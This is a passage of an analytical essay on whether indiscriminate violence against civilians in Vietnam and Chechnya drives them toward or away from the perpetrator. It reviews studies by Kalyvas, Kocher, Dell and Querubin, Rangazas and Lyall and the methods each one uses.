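# Whether indiscriminate violence drives civilians toward or away from the perpetrator

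## The question and the two opposing arguments

Armed forces that fight among civilians often kill or punish people without regard to what each of them has done. An army might shell a village because guerrillas slept there, or shoot hostages from the nearest town after an ambush. The officers who order this usually expect the survivors to stop helping the enemy. Some survivors do, but others join the enemy, and scholars disagree about which response is more common and what determines how people respond.

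Two careful studies reached very different findings. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, found that bombed hamlets in South Vietnam moved toward the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents the bombers meant to weaken. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, found that Chechen villages shelled by Russian forces later had fewer insurgent attacks than similar villages that were not shelled.

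Insurgents are irregular fighters who hide among civilians and contest the rule of a government or occupier. They depend on collaboration, meaning the information, food, shelter, taxes and recruits that civilians give to an armed side. Their opponents also need collaboration, especially information, because soldiers who cannot tell guerrillas from civilians do not know whom to fight. Either side can be the perpetrator, the side that commits the violence.

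### Indiscriminate and selective violence

The usual definitions come from the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas, who sorts violence by the level at which the perpetrator decides who is guilty (Kalyvas 2006, *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, from the chapter *A Theory of Irregular War I* onward). Violence is selective when the perpetrator targets particular people because it suspects them of particular acts. It is indiscriminate when the perpetrator chooses targets by a trait they share, such as living in a certain village. The German command in occupied Greece openly announced a policy of indiscriminate violence, saying that if it could not find the guilty, it would treat people with no connection to the deed as "co-responsible".

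Whether violence is selective or indiscriminate does not depend on how many people it kills. By one estimate the Viet Cong selectively assassinated as many as 50,000 people over a decade and a half, while an indiscriminate reprisal may kill ten. Indiscriminate violence is also rarely random. Perpetrators mostly choose victims by some criterion, usually location, although German patrols in Athens sometimes shot the first fifty people who came down a street.

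In a common middle case, the perpetrator chooses a village with care and then treats everyone in it alike. In the early 1980s, the Guatemalan army destroyed some villages and spared their neighbours, according to what it believed about guerrilla support in each. Kocher and colleagues call such targeting selective at the collective level and indiscriminate at the individual level. They class it as indiscriminate because a single villager cannot escape attack by behaving well when the army is judging the whole village. The villagers can escape only if they manage to act together.

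Selectivity is the degree to which a perpetrator is more likely to harm people who oppose it than people who do not. An army can try to be selective and do it badly, for instance because its informers lie. Civilians react to what they believe about the killing. Kalyvas points out that an army can attack isolated individuals almost at random and still deter others, so long as the neighbours think the victims had done something to provoke it.

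All this concerns perpetrators who want to rule the survivors. Kalyvas's theory excludes armies that want to expel or exterminate a population.

### Why it might drive civilians away

Most people stay out of rebellions, including people who would like the rebels to win. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in 1965, and Gordon Tullock applied it to revolutions in 1971. If the government falls, everyone who wanted it gone benefits, whether or not they fought, but those who fight risk being killed. Each person therefore does best to stay home and let others fight, which economists call free riding. By this reasoning, insurgents should have great trouble finding recruits.

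The explanation assumes that staying at home is fairly safe. Kalyvas and Kocher (2007) dispute this in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*. Neutrality protects nobody when an army shells a whole village. A threat works only if people believe the perpetrator will leave those who comply unharmed, and area shelling destroys this assurance. According to a German report from the occupied Soviet Union, an ordinary inhabitant believed that staying with the Germans meant death at the hands of one side or the other, while joining the partisans offered a chance of survival.

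Insurgents can also protect their members from indiscriminate violence by warning them of raids and giving them bunkers, escape routes and stores of food. In occupied Poland, members of the underground carried better identity papers than others, had answers ready for the police, and belonged to an organisation that could bribe officials for them. People outside the underground could die because they trusted their innocence to protect them. Kalyvas quotes a Greek villager whose neighbours with partisan ties slept outside the village at night, so the Germans caught only men who thought they had nothing to fear.

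Insurgents can then offer or withhold protection. The Viet Cong, for example, punished some tax evaders by sending them to hamlets that the government was shelling.

Anger also brings in recruits. People who lose a parent or a house to violence they did nothing to provoke may want revenge even at great risk, and some insurgents have ambushed soldiers near a village to provoke a reprisal against it. Scholars use the term "backlash" for resistance that would not have happened without the violence. But anger achieves little by itself. Armed leftists in Argentina tried to provoke the army into a terror that would start a revolution. The army did resort to terror, but it also destroyed the leftists, so the population had nobody left to join.

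### Why it might subdue them

The Argentine case suggests the opposing argument, which Lyall sets out most fully. Insurgents can benefit from a massacre only if they survive it and can protect people from the next one. If they cannot, civilians learn from the violence that the insurgents are weak and that having them nearby is dangerous.

Villagers may then turn on the insurgents, first petitioning them to stop, later siding with the government as a village, and finally forming an armed militia to keep them out. In October 1941 German troops burned the northern Greek villages of Ano Kerdilia and Kato Kerdilia and shot all 207 male inhabitants, after a small partisan group killed German soldiers. Men from the surrounding villages set up watch posts against the partisans and handed some of them to the Germans, and resistance in the area faded that winter. The partisan leader's niece, who was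 from a neighbouring village, told Kalyvas that the people of Kerdilia would have skinned him alive. Two years later German reprisals in Greece had no such effect. By then the partisans had a strong organisation, which protected civilians and punished those who helped the Germans.

Even when villagers plead with insurgents, the insurgents may refuse. In April 1944 the people of Malandreni, in southern Greece, learned that partisans planned to ambush a German officer visiting the village, and they asked the local Communist Party secretary to have the ambush called off. The regional boss asked whether the secretary was speaking for the Germans, and added that other villages that had been burned had joined the partisans. Insurgents who live by looting can ignore such pressure. Lyall expects it to work best on insurgents who lack outside support and need the goodwill of the people around them.

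Kocher and colleagues raise a further difficulty. Villagers who want to expel insurgents face the same free-rider problem as people who want to overthrow a government. Everyone gains if the insurgents leave, but the first person to speak up may be killed.

Shelling can weaken insurgents even if villagers take no action against them. People who flee take their taxes, food and labour with them, so the insurgents lose both supplies and cover. In South Vietnam's Dinh Tuong province, heavy shelling emptied much of the countryside. A Viet Cong cadre recalled that people there hated the Americans but moved to government camps out of fear, and that the areas where the insurgents were safe shrank.

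### The choice in numbers

To see where the two arguments differ, suppose a village has 1,000 adult men, of whom 900 are neutral and 100 are insurgents. Two insurgents die in combat every year whatever the army does to the village. The other deaths depend on the army's method and on whether the insurgents have shelter.

| What the army does in a year | Neutral men killed | Yearly risk if neutral | Insurgents killed, with the two in combat | Yearly risk if insurgent |
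|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shells the village; insurgents have bunkers and warning | 36 | 4% | 4 | 4% |
| Shells the village; insurgents have neither | 36 | 4% | 8 | 8% |
| Executes 15 suspects, 12 of them insurgents | 3 | 0.3% | 14 | 14% |
| Executes 15 suspects, 3 of them insurgents | 12 | 1.3% | 5 | 5% |

In the first row, joining adds no danger, so a man who is angry, believes in the cause or wants a rifle has no safety reason to hold back. If the shelling killed 45 neutral men instead of 36, joining would be safer than staying neutral. The second row changes only the insurgents' ability to protect themselves, and joining then doubles the risk. If the government also offers a guarded camp where the yearly risk is 1 percent, a frightened man will go there.

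Selective punishment, in the third row, kills far fewer people and deters much more. A neutral man has a one in 300 chance of being killed, and joining raises it to about one in seven. The last row has the same number of executions but worse information, so most of the dead are innocent. Joining is still more dangerous than staying neutral, but the gap falls from almost 14 percentage points to under 4.

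Actual figures on deaths among both civilians and rebels are rare. Kalyvas and Kocher provide them for the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, between September 1943 and September 1944. They estimate that the two sides together killed 4.82 percent of civilian men of military age. Of about 500 local rebels, 20, or 4 percent, died in action. They conclude that it was safer to be a combatant than a civilian.

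The difference between the two death rates is small. Five more rebel deaths would have reversed it, and the figure of 500 rebels is an estimate. The civilian rate also includes men whom the rebels killed. Counting only killings by the Germans and their Greek militias, it is 2.35 percent, well below the rebels' death rate of 4 percent. The figures still damage the free-rider argument, because they show that men could not count on being safe if they stayed neutral, but they do not establish that German violence alone made neutrality more dangerous than joining the rebels.

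Their other evidence concerns bad selection. The Phoenix Program was an American and South Vietnamese effort to identify secret Viet Cong agents by name and capture or kill them. From 1971 its staff marked a name as "confirmed" if three independent sources or one irrefutable source had identified the person. About 20 percent of the unconfirmed suspects were dead by the time the database closed, compared with 4.5 percent of the confirmed, 94 percent of whom were still at large. Kalyvas and Kocher infer that real agents knew how to hide, while innocent people did not and died in their place. By their most favourable estimate, the program killed 4.7 innocent people for every agent, a slightly worse ratio than in the last row of the table.

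One objection is that evidence against a suspect takes time to collect, so people became "confirmed" because they had lived long enough. Kalyvas and Kocher answer that the staff kept adding to the files of captured suspects, who were still confirmed less often than the dead. They concede that the database lacks the dates needed to settle the matter. The pattern of deaths is solid, but their ratio of 4.7 is much less so, because it also assumes that the gap between the two groups' fates matches the gap in their shares of innocent people.

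None of this implies that whole villages enlist. Kalyvas and Kocher warn that the size of a rebel army is a poor guide to how many people would join it, because insurgents with few weapons and little food turn volunteers away.

### Four things that studies measure

"Toward" and "away" can refer to several different outcomes, and a single act of violence can move them in different directions.

Attacks are the hardest measure to interpret, although they are the easiest to count. There may be no attacks in a village because the government holds it firmly, or because the insurgents hold it so firmly that they have nobody there to attack. Kocher and colleagues prefer to measure territorial control, the degree to which one side can move, govern and punish in a place and keep the other side out. They suggest that this difference in measurement may be one reason their result differs from the result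 for Chechnya.

An army needs information from civilians to become more selective, and they give it when they think they will survive doing so. Kalyvas expects most denunciations where one side is clearly stronger but not in complete control. He expects none where the two sides are equally strong, because the victim's family can denounce the informer in return. So if villagers give an army no information after a bombardment, the bombardment may have angered them, or the army may have failed to protect them from the insurgents.

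Attitudes are even harder to observe, because people in a war zone have good reason to hide them. In the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa, the same farmer might attend a communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning. The Viet Cong could then report that 90 percent of the villagers backed the revolution, while the village chief reported that more than 95 percent had voted. Both were counting compliance, which means doing what an armed side demands, regardless of one's opinion of it. Loyalty is support that persists when the threat of punishment is gone. The refugees of Dinh Tuong complied with the government, but nothing suggests that they were loyal to it.

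### Why simple comparisons mislead

The simplest test of the two arguments is whether places that suffered more violence later had more insurgents, but this comparison can mislead because armies bomb places where insurgents are already strong. Those places would probably have had more insurgents a year later even without the bombing, so the comparison makes bombing look more counterproductive than it is. It can also make violence look more effective than it is. If an army shells a village after an unusually bad month, attacks may fall simply because the bad month has passed.

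Lyall uses Liakhovo, a Russian village under German occupation in 1941, to show how complicated the sequence of events can be. The village elder, some villagers and German soldiers robbed a partisan base. When the partisans demanded their goods back, the elder promised to return them but tried to hide instead, and died on the road. The Germans sent a convoy of soldiers, which the partisans destroyed, killing all seven men. German tanks then razed the village. Afterwards the number of partisan bands in the surrounding region rose from 39 to 74, and by 1944, 24,202 local people had joined the partisans.

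This sequence of events does not establish that the razing of Liakhovo caused a backlash. The Germans razed the village in response to a partisan attack, which was a response to something earlier, so a historian who starts the story one step sooner or later will find a different cause. There is also nothing to compare Liakhovo with. Suppose that attacks around it rose from four a month to eight, while attacks around a similar village that the Germans left standing rose from four to twelve (these figures are invented). The destruction of Liakhovo would then have held resistance down, even though resistance there doubled. Testimony does not solve the problem, because researchers interview people who became insurgents and seldom hear from those who thought about it but were too frightened.

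Much of the older evidence has this weakness, which Kalyvas acknowledged. He formally proposes that indiscriminate violence is counterproductive in civil war, and supports this with examples from dozens of conflicts, from the Vendée in the 1790s to Iraq after 2003. He also reports exceptions in the Philippines around 1900, Missouri during the American Civil War and Guatemala in the 1980s, where civilians turned to the side that was hurting them because the insurgents could not protect them. He therefore expects such violence to succeed where the insurgents are very weak and to fail where they are reasonably strong. But he calls the proposition "a conjecture" and says that it "is not based on systematic research". Nobody had compared similar places with and without the violence, or knew how many people would have joined the insurgents anyway.

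## Vietnam: bombed hamlets and Viet Cong control

The American war in South Vietnam left the kind of records that the older evidence lacked. Pilots reported where they dropped bombs, and American officers rated every month who controlled each of some 10,000 hamlets, the clusters of houses that made up a village. Researchers can therefore take hamlets that had the same rating in July and compare who controlled the bombed and unbombed ones in December, after the September bombing.

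### Why American officials expected bombing to work

Dell and Querubin (2017) estimate in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* that about 500 pounds of explosives fell on South Vietnam for every inhabitant. Over the whole war, the United States dropped more than twice the tonnage dropped in the Second World War.

Officials expected the bombing to subdue the Viet Cong partly by frightening people and partly by displacing them. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told President Johnson that reprisals would "set a higher price for the future upon all adventures of guerrilla warfare". General William Westmoreland, who commanded the American forces, said the air war "does deprive the enemy of population, doesn't it?"

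Aircraft also scattered leaflets. One showed a flattened village with the words "if you support the Viet Cong, your village will look like this". Another told people to save their lives by asking the Viet Cong to leave, though Dell and Querubin wonder how unarmed farmers could have done that. The threat also came without assurance, because leaflets dropped from a great height could drift for kilometres and a family that picked one up could not tell whether its own village was on a target list.

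Bombs could not single out guilty people. Half of those dropped by the F-105, a common bomber, landed more than 447 feet from the target. A South Vietnamese province chief or higher official had to approve each strike, but approval was easy to get. Kocher and colleagues found no direct evidence that American commanders set out to terrorise civilians throughout South Vietnam, though some units may have done so unofficially. The bombing was indiscriminate by their definition whether or not it was meant to terrorise.

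### The Hamlet Evaluation System

Before the ratings became systematic, officials had strong reasons to report good news. In December 1966, South Vietnamese officials formally declared three hamlets near Saigon "pacified". The American analyst Daniel Ellsberg reports in *The Day Loc Tien Was Pacified* that teams had worked there for about ten weeks and that the American advisers doubted the teams had achieved anything fundamental. The district chief was satisfied, however. "They're anxious to finish up their 1966 program," an American major explained, so that they could start on the 1967 hamlets.

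The Hamlet Evaluation System began the following year. In each of South Vietnam's 261 districts, an American officer, usually a major or above, lived with a small staff and advised the local government. This district senior adviser rated every hamlet in the district, typically about 36. At first the adviser simply gave each hamlet a letter from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Two studies in 1968 found that the letters often did not match conditions on the ground, so the United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective method.

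From July 1969 the advisers answered 169 questions about each hamlet, some monthly and some quarterly. They reported, for example, whether Viet Cong fighters were present, whether the local government collected taxes and whether children could reach a school. The advisers and their staffs got the answers from visits, from interviews with residents and from their South Vietnamese counterparts. A computer in Saigon turned the answers into ratings.

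Many historians distrust the results, mainly because they think the figures made the American side look more successful than it was. David Donovan, a former adviser, wrote in a memoir that overworked officers passed the questionnaires to subordinates or filled them in hastily, and raised the scores over time to fake progress. Dell and Querubin doubt that officers generally inflated the scores this way, because scores tended to get worse over the years they study.

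Kocher and colleagues accept that the ratings may overstate government control, but argue that this matters little because they compare hamlets with one another rather than estimate how many the government held. One agency rated the hamlets and another recorded the bombing, so it would have been hard to falsify both sets of records together. Anyone who did so would have had to want the bombing to look like a failure.

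Their answer does not rule out that the bombing itself influenced the security ratings. An adviser who lived in the district would usually have known where the bombs fell. If he took a strike as a sign that the Viet Cong were nearby, he might have rated a bombed hamlet as less secure when nothing there had changed. The best check is evidence collected by people other than the advisers, and Dell and Querubin later supplied some.

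### Bombed and unbombed hamlets in 1969

Kocher and colleagues study July to December 1969 because earlier ratings were cruder, many later ones are missing from the archives, and by 1971 there was almost no bombing near hamlets. During those months the government was gaining ground, and there was a lull in the ground war but there were many air strikes.

The study measures control with an index of Viet Cong military presence and activity around each hamlet, from 1 (fully government-controlled) to 5 (fully insurgent-controlled). It measures bombing by counting the sorties that struck within two kilometres of a hamlet's centre, using locations that pilots reported the same day. A sortie typically involved several aircraft and about 14 weapons. In September 1969, 896 of the 10,075 hamlets had at least one sortie that close.

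Simply comparing bombed with unbombed hamlets would mislead, for the reason Lyall's Liakhovo case illustrates. In *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, Kalyvas and Kocher had already found that government and American forces used indiscriminate violence mainly where the rebels were most dominant. Hamlets under full insurgent control were bombed about ten times as much as those under full government control. Kocher and colleagues therefore grouped the hamlets by their July rating and compared bombed with unbombed hamlets within each group. The table, calculated from their counts, gives the share of each group that was under moderate or full insurgent control in December.

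| Rating in July 1969 | Insurgent-controlled in December, if not bombed in September | Insurgent-controlled in December, if bombed | Number bombed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full government control | 1% | 0% | 10 |
| Moderate government control | 3% | 8% | 135 |
| Contested | 17% | 21% | 249 |
| Moderate insurgent control | 50% | 61% | 213 |
| Full insurgent control | 84% | 92% | 289 |

The gap is wider among the hamlets that the insurgents held completely. Of the 289 that aircraft bombed, 213 (74 percent) were still fully under insurgent control in December, compared with 213 of the 420 that aircraft did not bomb (51 percent). The differences among contested hamlets and among fully government-held ones are small enough to be due to chance.

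Most of these changes in control favoured the government. Bombed hamlets seldom fell to the Viet Cong outright. More often they stayed under Viet Cong control while similar hamlets nearby moved towards government control, so the bombing seems mainly to have slowed a government advance that was already under way.

### Matching and the first use of instrumental variables

Two hamlets with the same rating in July may still have differed in ways that made one more likely to be bombed. Kocher and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways.

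The researchers matched each bombed hamlet with an unbombed one that was similar in its July rating, the average rating in the surrounding district, population, wealth (judged by televisions and motor vehicles), rough terrain and distance to the nearest international border. A search algorithm tried many ways of weighting these traits and kept the one that made the two groups most alike. In the matched sample of 1,273 hamlets, bombing made a fully insurgent hamlet about 13 percentage points more likely to stay that way and a moderately government-held hamlet about 10 points less likely to keep its rating.

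Matching can only balance recorded traits. If a planner sent aircraft to a hamlet because he had heard that a Viet Cong battalion was on its way there, the data would not show it. Kocher and colleagues worried most about the missing record of ground troops. If soldiers swept some hamlets in the autumn and aircraft bombed the ones that soldiers avoided, the bombed hamlets would do worse because nobody had swept them. Kocher and colleagues think this unlikely, since the rules generally required air strikes near hamlets to involve an air controller on the ground or a ground assault in progress.

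Their other remedy is an instrumental variable. Suppose a commander tossed a coin for each hamlet and sent more aircraft when it came up heads. The heads and tails hamlets would be alike on average, even in ways nobody had measured. If more of the heads hamlets later went over to the Viet Cong, the extra aircraft must be the reason, because the coin could not have affected them in any other way. The coin is the instrument in this example. An instrument must change the amount of bombing and affect the outcome only through that change.

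In place of random assignment, Kocher and colleagues used each hamlet's control ratings in July and August, which affected the September bombing because aircraft went where the Viet Cong were. They compared hamlets with the same September rating to block other routes by which the earlier ratings could affect control in December. Assuming that the September bombing was then the only remaining route, they again found that bombing strengthened the Viet Cong.

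Dell and Querubin object that a past value of the outcome is unlikely to be a valid instrument here. For example, advisers might rate two hamlets as contested in September, though insurgents had held one all summer and the government had held the other. The Viet Cong are more likely to regain the first even without bombing, because they may still have tunnels, relatives and secret party members there that the rating misses. Earlier control would then affect control in December independently of bombing.

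Kocher and colleagues ran a standard test of whether the July and August ratings, used separately, lead to the same answer, and they do. But both ratings measure the same thing a month apart, so if one is a bad instrument, the other is probably bad in the same way, and the two would agree anyway.

The size of the estimates is another reason for caution. In one version, bombing moves a hamlet 9.2 points toward the insurgents on a five-step scale, where the largest possible move is four points. Fitting a straight line to such a scale may explain part of this, but the estimates would also be too large if the method attributed to bombing changes that came from the hamlets' earlier history. The matched comparison, which finds gaps of 10 to 13 percentage points, is more believable, though it could still be biased by information that the planners had and the data do not record.

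### Two hamlets and a rounded score

Dell and Querubin found something much closer to a coin toss in the way the computer rounded its scores.

The computer sorted most of the 169 questions into 19 topics. For each topic, it began by treating all five security grades as equally likely, then adjusted these probabilities after each answer, using a table of how often that answer would occur in hamlets of each grade. The designers had filled in one set of tables by surveying officers, who disagreed widely, and averaging their replies after dropping the outliers. Each topic received a score between 1 and 5, with 5 the most secure, which the computer rounded to a whole number. Fixed rules then combined the 19 whole numbers, two or three at a time, into one grade for the hamlet.

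Only that final grade reached the people who planned air strikes. More than half of all air attacks were not made in response to fresh intelligence. Corps commanders planned most attacks in advance to fill a quota, and a hamlet's grade was one of the things they considered.

Dell and Querubin illustrate the effect with a simplified version that has only two topics. Two hamlets both score 4.7 on the first topic, which rounds to 5. On the second topic, one scores 4.49 and the other 4.50. This difference doesn't matter in daily life, but 4.49 rounds down to 4 and 4.50 rounds up to 5. The combining rule averages the two rounded scores and drops any fraction, so the first hamlet gets 4, a B, and the second gets 5, an A.

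A hamlet just below the line between A and B had about a 10 percent chance of a strike near its inhabited area in a given month, compared with about 5 percent for a hamlet just above it. Strikes then made the lower-scoring hamlet less secure, and the adviser's next answers reflected this, so its score fell further and more strikes followed.

The computer had kept the unrounded scores only in memory, so Dell and Querubin recalculated them. They took the advisers' answers from magnetic tapes in the National Archives and the tables of odds from uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair, an army post in Washington. They then compared hamlets on either side of the nearest cutoff.

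Several checks support treating the rounding as chance. Advisers could not deliberately move a hamlet over a line, because they saw neither the unrounded score nor the tables. Before the scoring, hamlets on the two sides looked similar on dozens of measures, including Viet Cong attacks back to 1964. Planners did not receive the scores from a trial run in 1969, and hamlets just below a line received no extra strikes that year. The grade also did not direct American or South Vietnamese ground operations, naval attacks, militia units or aid teams in the next quarter.

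Between 1970 and the American withdrawal, the share of months with strikes was 4.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a cutoff than in hamlets just above it. The published estimates imply that the hamlets below the cutoff were also about 4.5 points more likely to have a Viet Cong guerrilla squad, or roughly one point more likely for each extra point in the share of months with strikes. The average hamlet had strikes in 26 percent of months, so at that rate, going from no bombing to average bombing raises the chance of a squad by about 27 points.

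### What average bombing did to a hamlet

The table gives the same calculation for several outcomes. The last column shows 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Average over all hamlets studied | Change from no bombing to average bombing | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village has an active guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 points | +5 to +49 |
| Viet Cong political branch is active | 25% | +25 | +6 to +45 |
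| Viet Cong extort money or goods from residents | 27% | +23 | +2 to +44 |
| Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians in a month | 16% | +9 | −1 to +18 |
| Local government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 | −47 to −2 |
| Children have access to primary school | 88% | −16 | −32 to −1 |
| Share of households active in civic groups | 29% | −13 | −27 to 0 |

All the changes favour the insurgents, but the estimates are imprecise. The true effect on guerrilla squads could be anywhere from 5 to nearly 50 points, and the data do not quite rule out that bombing left attacks unchanged. The headline numbers are also extrapolated. Rounding changed the share of bombed months by 4.4 points, and the calculation assumes that a change six times as large would have six times the effect.

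Dell and Querubin measure bombing by the advisers' reports of whether friendly air or artillery fire struck near a populated area, because the air force's records for these years are fragmentary. Since the grade made no difference to ground troops, they attribute the extra strikes mainly to aircraft.

The same advisers therefore supplied the bombing data, the scores and most of the outcomes, so an adviser who took a strike as a sign of the enemy could again have biased the results. Dell and Querubin check for this using records the advisers did not write. Army files list more American operations and American-initiated attacks near the more heavily bombed hamlets as the war went on, which fits troops responding to worsening security. In surveys by South Vietnamese interviewers, people in hamlets scored just below a cutoff reported more Viet Cong terrorism and thought less of their local officials.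 South Vietnamese staff also ran the rating system for a year after the Americans left, and the estimated effect in that year is statistically indistinguishable from the earlier one. This evidence is less precise than the main data, but an American adviser's assumptions could not have produced it.

The rise in guerrilla squads is the most direct evidence on whether civilians moved toward the Viet Cong. The squads consisted of part-time fighters from the village itself, so headquarters could not have raised their number by transferring men from elsewhere. Dell and Querubin also looked at hamlets within ten kilometres of the bombed ones, where people should have learned from their neighbours' fate if Bundy's reasoning was right. They found little change there, and most of it was in the same direction as in the bombed hamlets.

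There is also little evidence that bombing emptied the countryside, as Westmoreland had hoped. Hamlets lost people throughout these years, but bombing had no clear effect on how fast. A peasant who moved to Saigon after his hamlet was destroyed said that some of his neighbours had done the same but gone back because they could not make a living in the government's area.

Dell and Querubin lean toward grievance as the reason the bombing backfired. The economic damage was smaller and slower to appear than the loss of security, and South Vietnam's subsistence farms had little capital to destroy. RAND interviewed 2,400 Viet Cong defectors and prisoners between 1964 and 1968, and the volunteers among them complained about the government more often than the conscripts did. But volunteers also reported more economic hardship, and neither finding distinguishes anger from the calculation that the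 insurgents offered better protection.

About 81 percent of the hamlets studied lay near the two highest cutoffs, between A and B or between B and C, where the government was fairly secure. The estimates mainly measure what happened when planners with a quota and little information bombed hamlets that were at most partly hostile. They don't cover strikes on important targets about which planners had detailed intelligence, because planners would have bombed those whatever their grade.

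### The line between the Army and the Marines

Dell and Querubin also used the boundary between two of South Vietnam's four military regions. Until March 1970 the Marine Corps commanded the northernmost region, and the Army commanded the one next to it. The Marines put small units in villages alongside local militia, built schools and clinics, and held back heavy weapons where they worked with residents. The Army relied on firepower and large sweeps. Austin Long, a military historian, studied districts that passed from the Marines to the Army in 1967. He found that the Army fired 88 percent of its shells there as "harassment and interdiction", at regular intervals and toward no specific target, and that the flow of refugees increased fivefold.

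Dell and Querubin compared 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary. Hamlets on the Marine side were 56 percentage points less likely to have an armed Viet Cong presence and 48 points less likely to be attacked by the Viet Cong. They also had better schooling and health care. The Viet Cong's political branch was equally active on both sides, so the Marines seem to have kept armed insurgents away without removing the organisation behind them.

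In surveys, people in the Marine region were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans. Only 13 surveyed hamlets lay within 25 kilometres of the boundary, so this comparison includes places up to 100 kilometres away, where much else differed. People may also have given the answer that seemed safest, because their own government was questioning them in wartime.

The 56-point gap is also somewhat doubtful. Armed presence averaged only 32 percent across the strip, so the estimate depends heavily on the trend the statistical model fits toward the boundary. The Marine side had more roads and possibly more military posts in 1929, before either force arrived. Marine officers could spend a full year in combat positions, while Army officers changed jobs after six months.

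Even a clean comparison would test several things at once, including the shelling, the clinics and the soldiers living in the village. Dell and Querubin conclude that the gap is hard to explain without the difference in strategy, but they do not claim to know which part of the strategy mattered. They also leave open whether the Marines' approach worked better than staying away would have.

### Shelling, crops and the insurgents' economy

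The main evidence on the other side comes from the Mekong Delta, especially Dinh Tuong, where heavy shelling drove people into government camps and the Viet Cong lost ground. David Elliott's 2003 history of the revolution there, *The Vietnamese War*, is hard to dismiss as a defense of firepower, because Elliott criticizes the hamlet ratings and holds that many civilians died despite the rules on air strikes.

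Witnesses on the communist side described the same thing. An informant quoted in *Villager Attitudes During the Final Decade* noticed that the Front, the Viet Cong's political organisation, was most active in quiet areas and was weakening where government forces were active. He concluded, "as a pure military statement", that shelling helped the government, because it had become hard to get villagers in shelled areas to do the work that offensives required. According to *The Mechanics of a Protracted War*, bombardment also levelled the insurgents' new schools and medical stations, and the Front had to postpone the social reforms that had won it support.

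Such testimony lacks a comparison group, and the quiet areas the informant described may have been quiet because the Viet Cong already held them firmly. Dell and Querubin found no clear movement out of bombed hamlets, but their data begin in 1970, when many people who could leave may already have left. The bombing that resulted from rounding was also light compared with the shelling of Dinh Tuong.

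Stephen Rangazas's *Breaking Insurgent Economies*, a 2025 George Washington University dissertation, offers a theory that could accommodate both sets of findings. It separates two purposes that indiscriminate violence can serve. Punitive violence threatens civilians so that they will choose to stop helping the insurgents, but it can backfire when, for example, bombing angers them. Economic violence, such as destroying crops or moving farmers out by force, takes away their means of helping. It works even on people it has made into enemies, because a family without a rice crop cannot pay the insurgents a rice tax.

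Rangazas adds that where violence occurs matters as much as its purpose. In three chapters on Vietnam, he uses archival data to examine forced resettlement, chemical crop destruction, bombing and collective punishment. He concludes that punitive violence backfires, particularly in contested areas, and that economic violence in insurgent-controlled areas weakens the insurgents. *Breaking Insurgent Economies*, the Belfer Center's notice for a seminar he gave at Harvard, reports that violence in the Mekong Delta between 1964 and 1970 exhausted the population more than it mobilised it.

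Wartime evidence on crop destruction points the other way. *Effects of Crop Spraying in South Vietnam*, a Pentagon summary of two RAND studies, draws on 206 interviews with former Viet Cong and other civilians, economic statistics, and spraying records. The studies found that spraying had no significant effect on the enemy's food supply and might be counterproductive because it turned people outside the Viet Cong against the government. If the Viet Cong could buy or tax rice elsewhere, the farmers whose fields were sprayed bore the loss. The interviews are too few to show that this held across the whole country, and the studies cover only spraying, whereas Rangazas also counts resettlement, which removes farmers as well as crops.

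Kocher and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile with Rangazas's argument, because the gap between bombed and unbombed hamlets is widest in places that the insurgents held completely, where he expects economic violence to succeed. He might reply that much of the bombing was punitive, though a bomb that kills buffalo and craters paddy fields does economic damage whatever its purpose. The measures also differ. The 1969 ratings record whether Viet Cong units were present and active around a hamlet, not how much rice or how many recruits it still supplied, so the Viet Cong could have stayed in control of a bombed hamlet but got much less out of it. Dell and Querubin's data cannot settle the question, because the advisers did not collect answers for hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled outright.

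## Chechnya: shelled villages and insurgent attacks

Nobody recorded who controlled each Chechen village, as American officers did every month for hamlets in South Vietnam, so Lyall's study, the main one on Russian shelling in Chechnya, uses insurgent attacks instead. Lyall compared attacks before and after shelling in villages that were hit and in similar villages that were not, and found that shelling reduced attacks over the next three months. Later interviews in Chechen villages suggest that revenge came after those three months.

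### The war and the two artillery bases

Chechnya is a small, mostly Muslim republic on Russia's southern edge. It fought Russia from 1994 to 1996 and then governed itself in practice for three years. In August 1999 two Islamist commanders based there, Shamil Basayev and a fighter known as Khattab, invaded neighbouring Dagestan. Russian and local forces drove them back, and the Russian army re-entered Chechnya that October. After several brutal urban battles, the insurgents gave up open fighting in spring 2000 and turned to ambushes and mines. They had 70 to 80 groups of 10 to 25 fighters each, against nearly 80,000 Russian soldiers in an area the size of New Jersey. An estimated 15,000 to 25,000 civilians and at least 5,000 Russian soldiers have died since 1999. About 5,000 people disappeared, many of them during sweeps, in which troops sealed off a village and checked everyone's identity.

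Lyall chose Chechnya because backlash should have been easy to find there. Observers often said that each side's brutality provoked more from the other.

The artillery fired from two bases, Shali and Khankala. Each had 18 heavy guns with a range of 30 kilometres. The locations were officially secret, so Lyall drew a 30-kilometre circle around each place the shells had hit, looked for where the circles crossed, and confirmed the sites on satellite images. Between June 2000 and December 2005, 159 strikes hit 73 of the 147 settlements within range. The strikes killed at least 265 people, wounded 368, and damaged or destroyed at least 583 buildings and farms.

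Lyall counted a strike only if it landed in or near a settlement and at least two independent sources reported it. He left out shelling of forests and shelling that supported Russian troops in battle.

### Why the shelling was close to random

The rounding of hamlet scores in Vietnam was effectively random because nobody could control it. Lyall argues that Russian shelling in Chechnya was nearly as random, for a different reason at each base.

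Shali accounted for 71 percent of the strikes. Its main task was harassment and interdiction, which Russian soldiers call "disturbing fire" and which made up most of the Army's shelling in some Vietnamese districts. Crews fire on random days, at random intervals and for varying lengths of time, without any evidence that the enemy is moving, so that insurgents cannot know when it is safe to travel. Civilians cannot predict the fire either, and shells that fail to explode stay dangerous for years. Aid organisations shipped firewood to four heavily forested Chechen districts because there were too many of these shells in the woods. Insurgents turned some of the shells into bombs.

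Lyall attributes the shelling from Khankala, the main Russian base, mostly to drunkenness and accidents. Russian prosecutors charged some soldiers with firing artillery while drunk, and villagers petitioned the authorities to stop the shelling. One Russian commander said soldiers "get drunk as pigs, lob out a few shells, claim combat pay".
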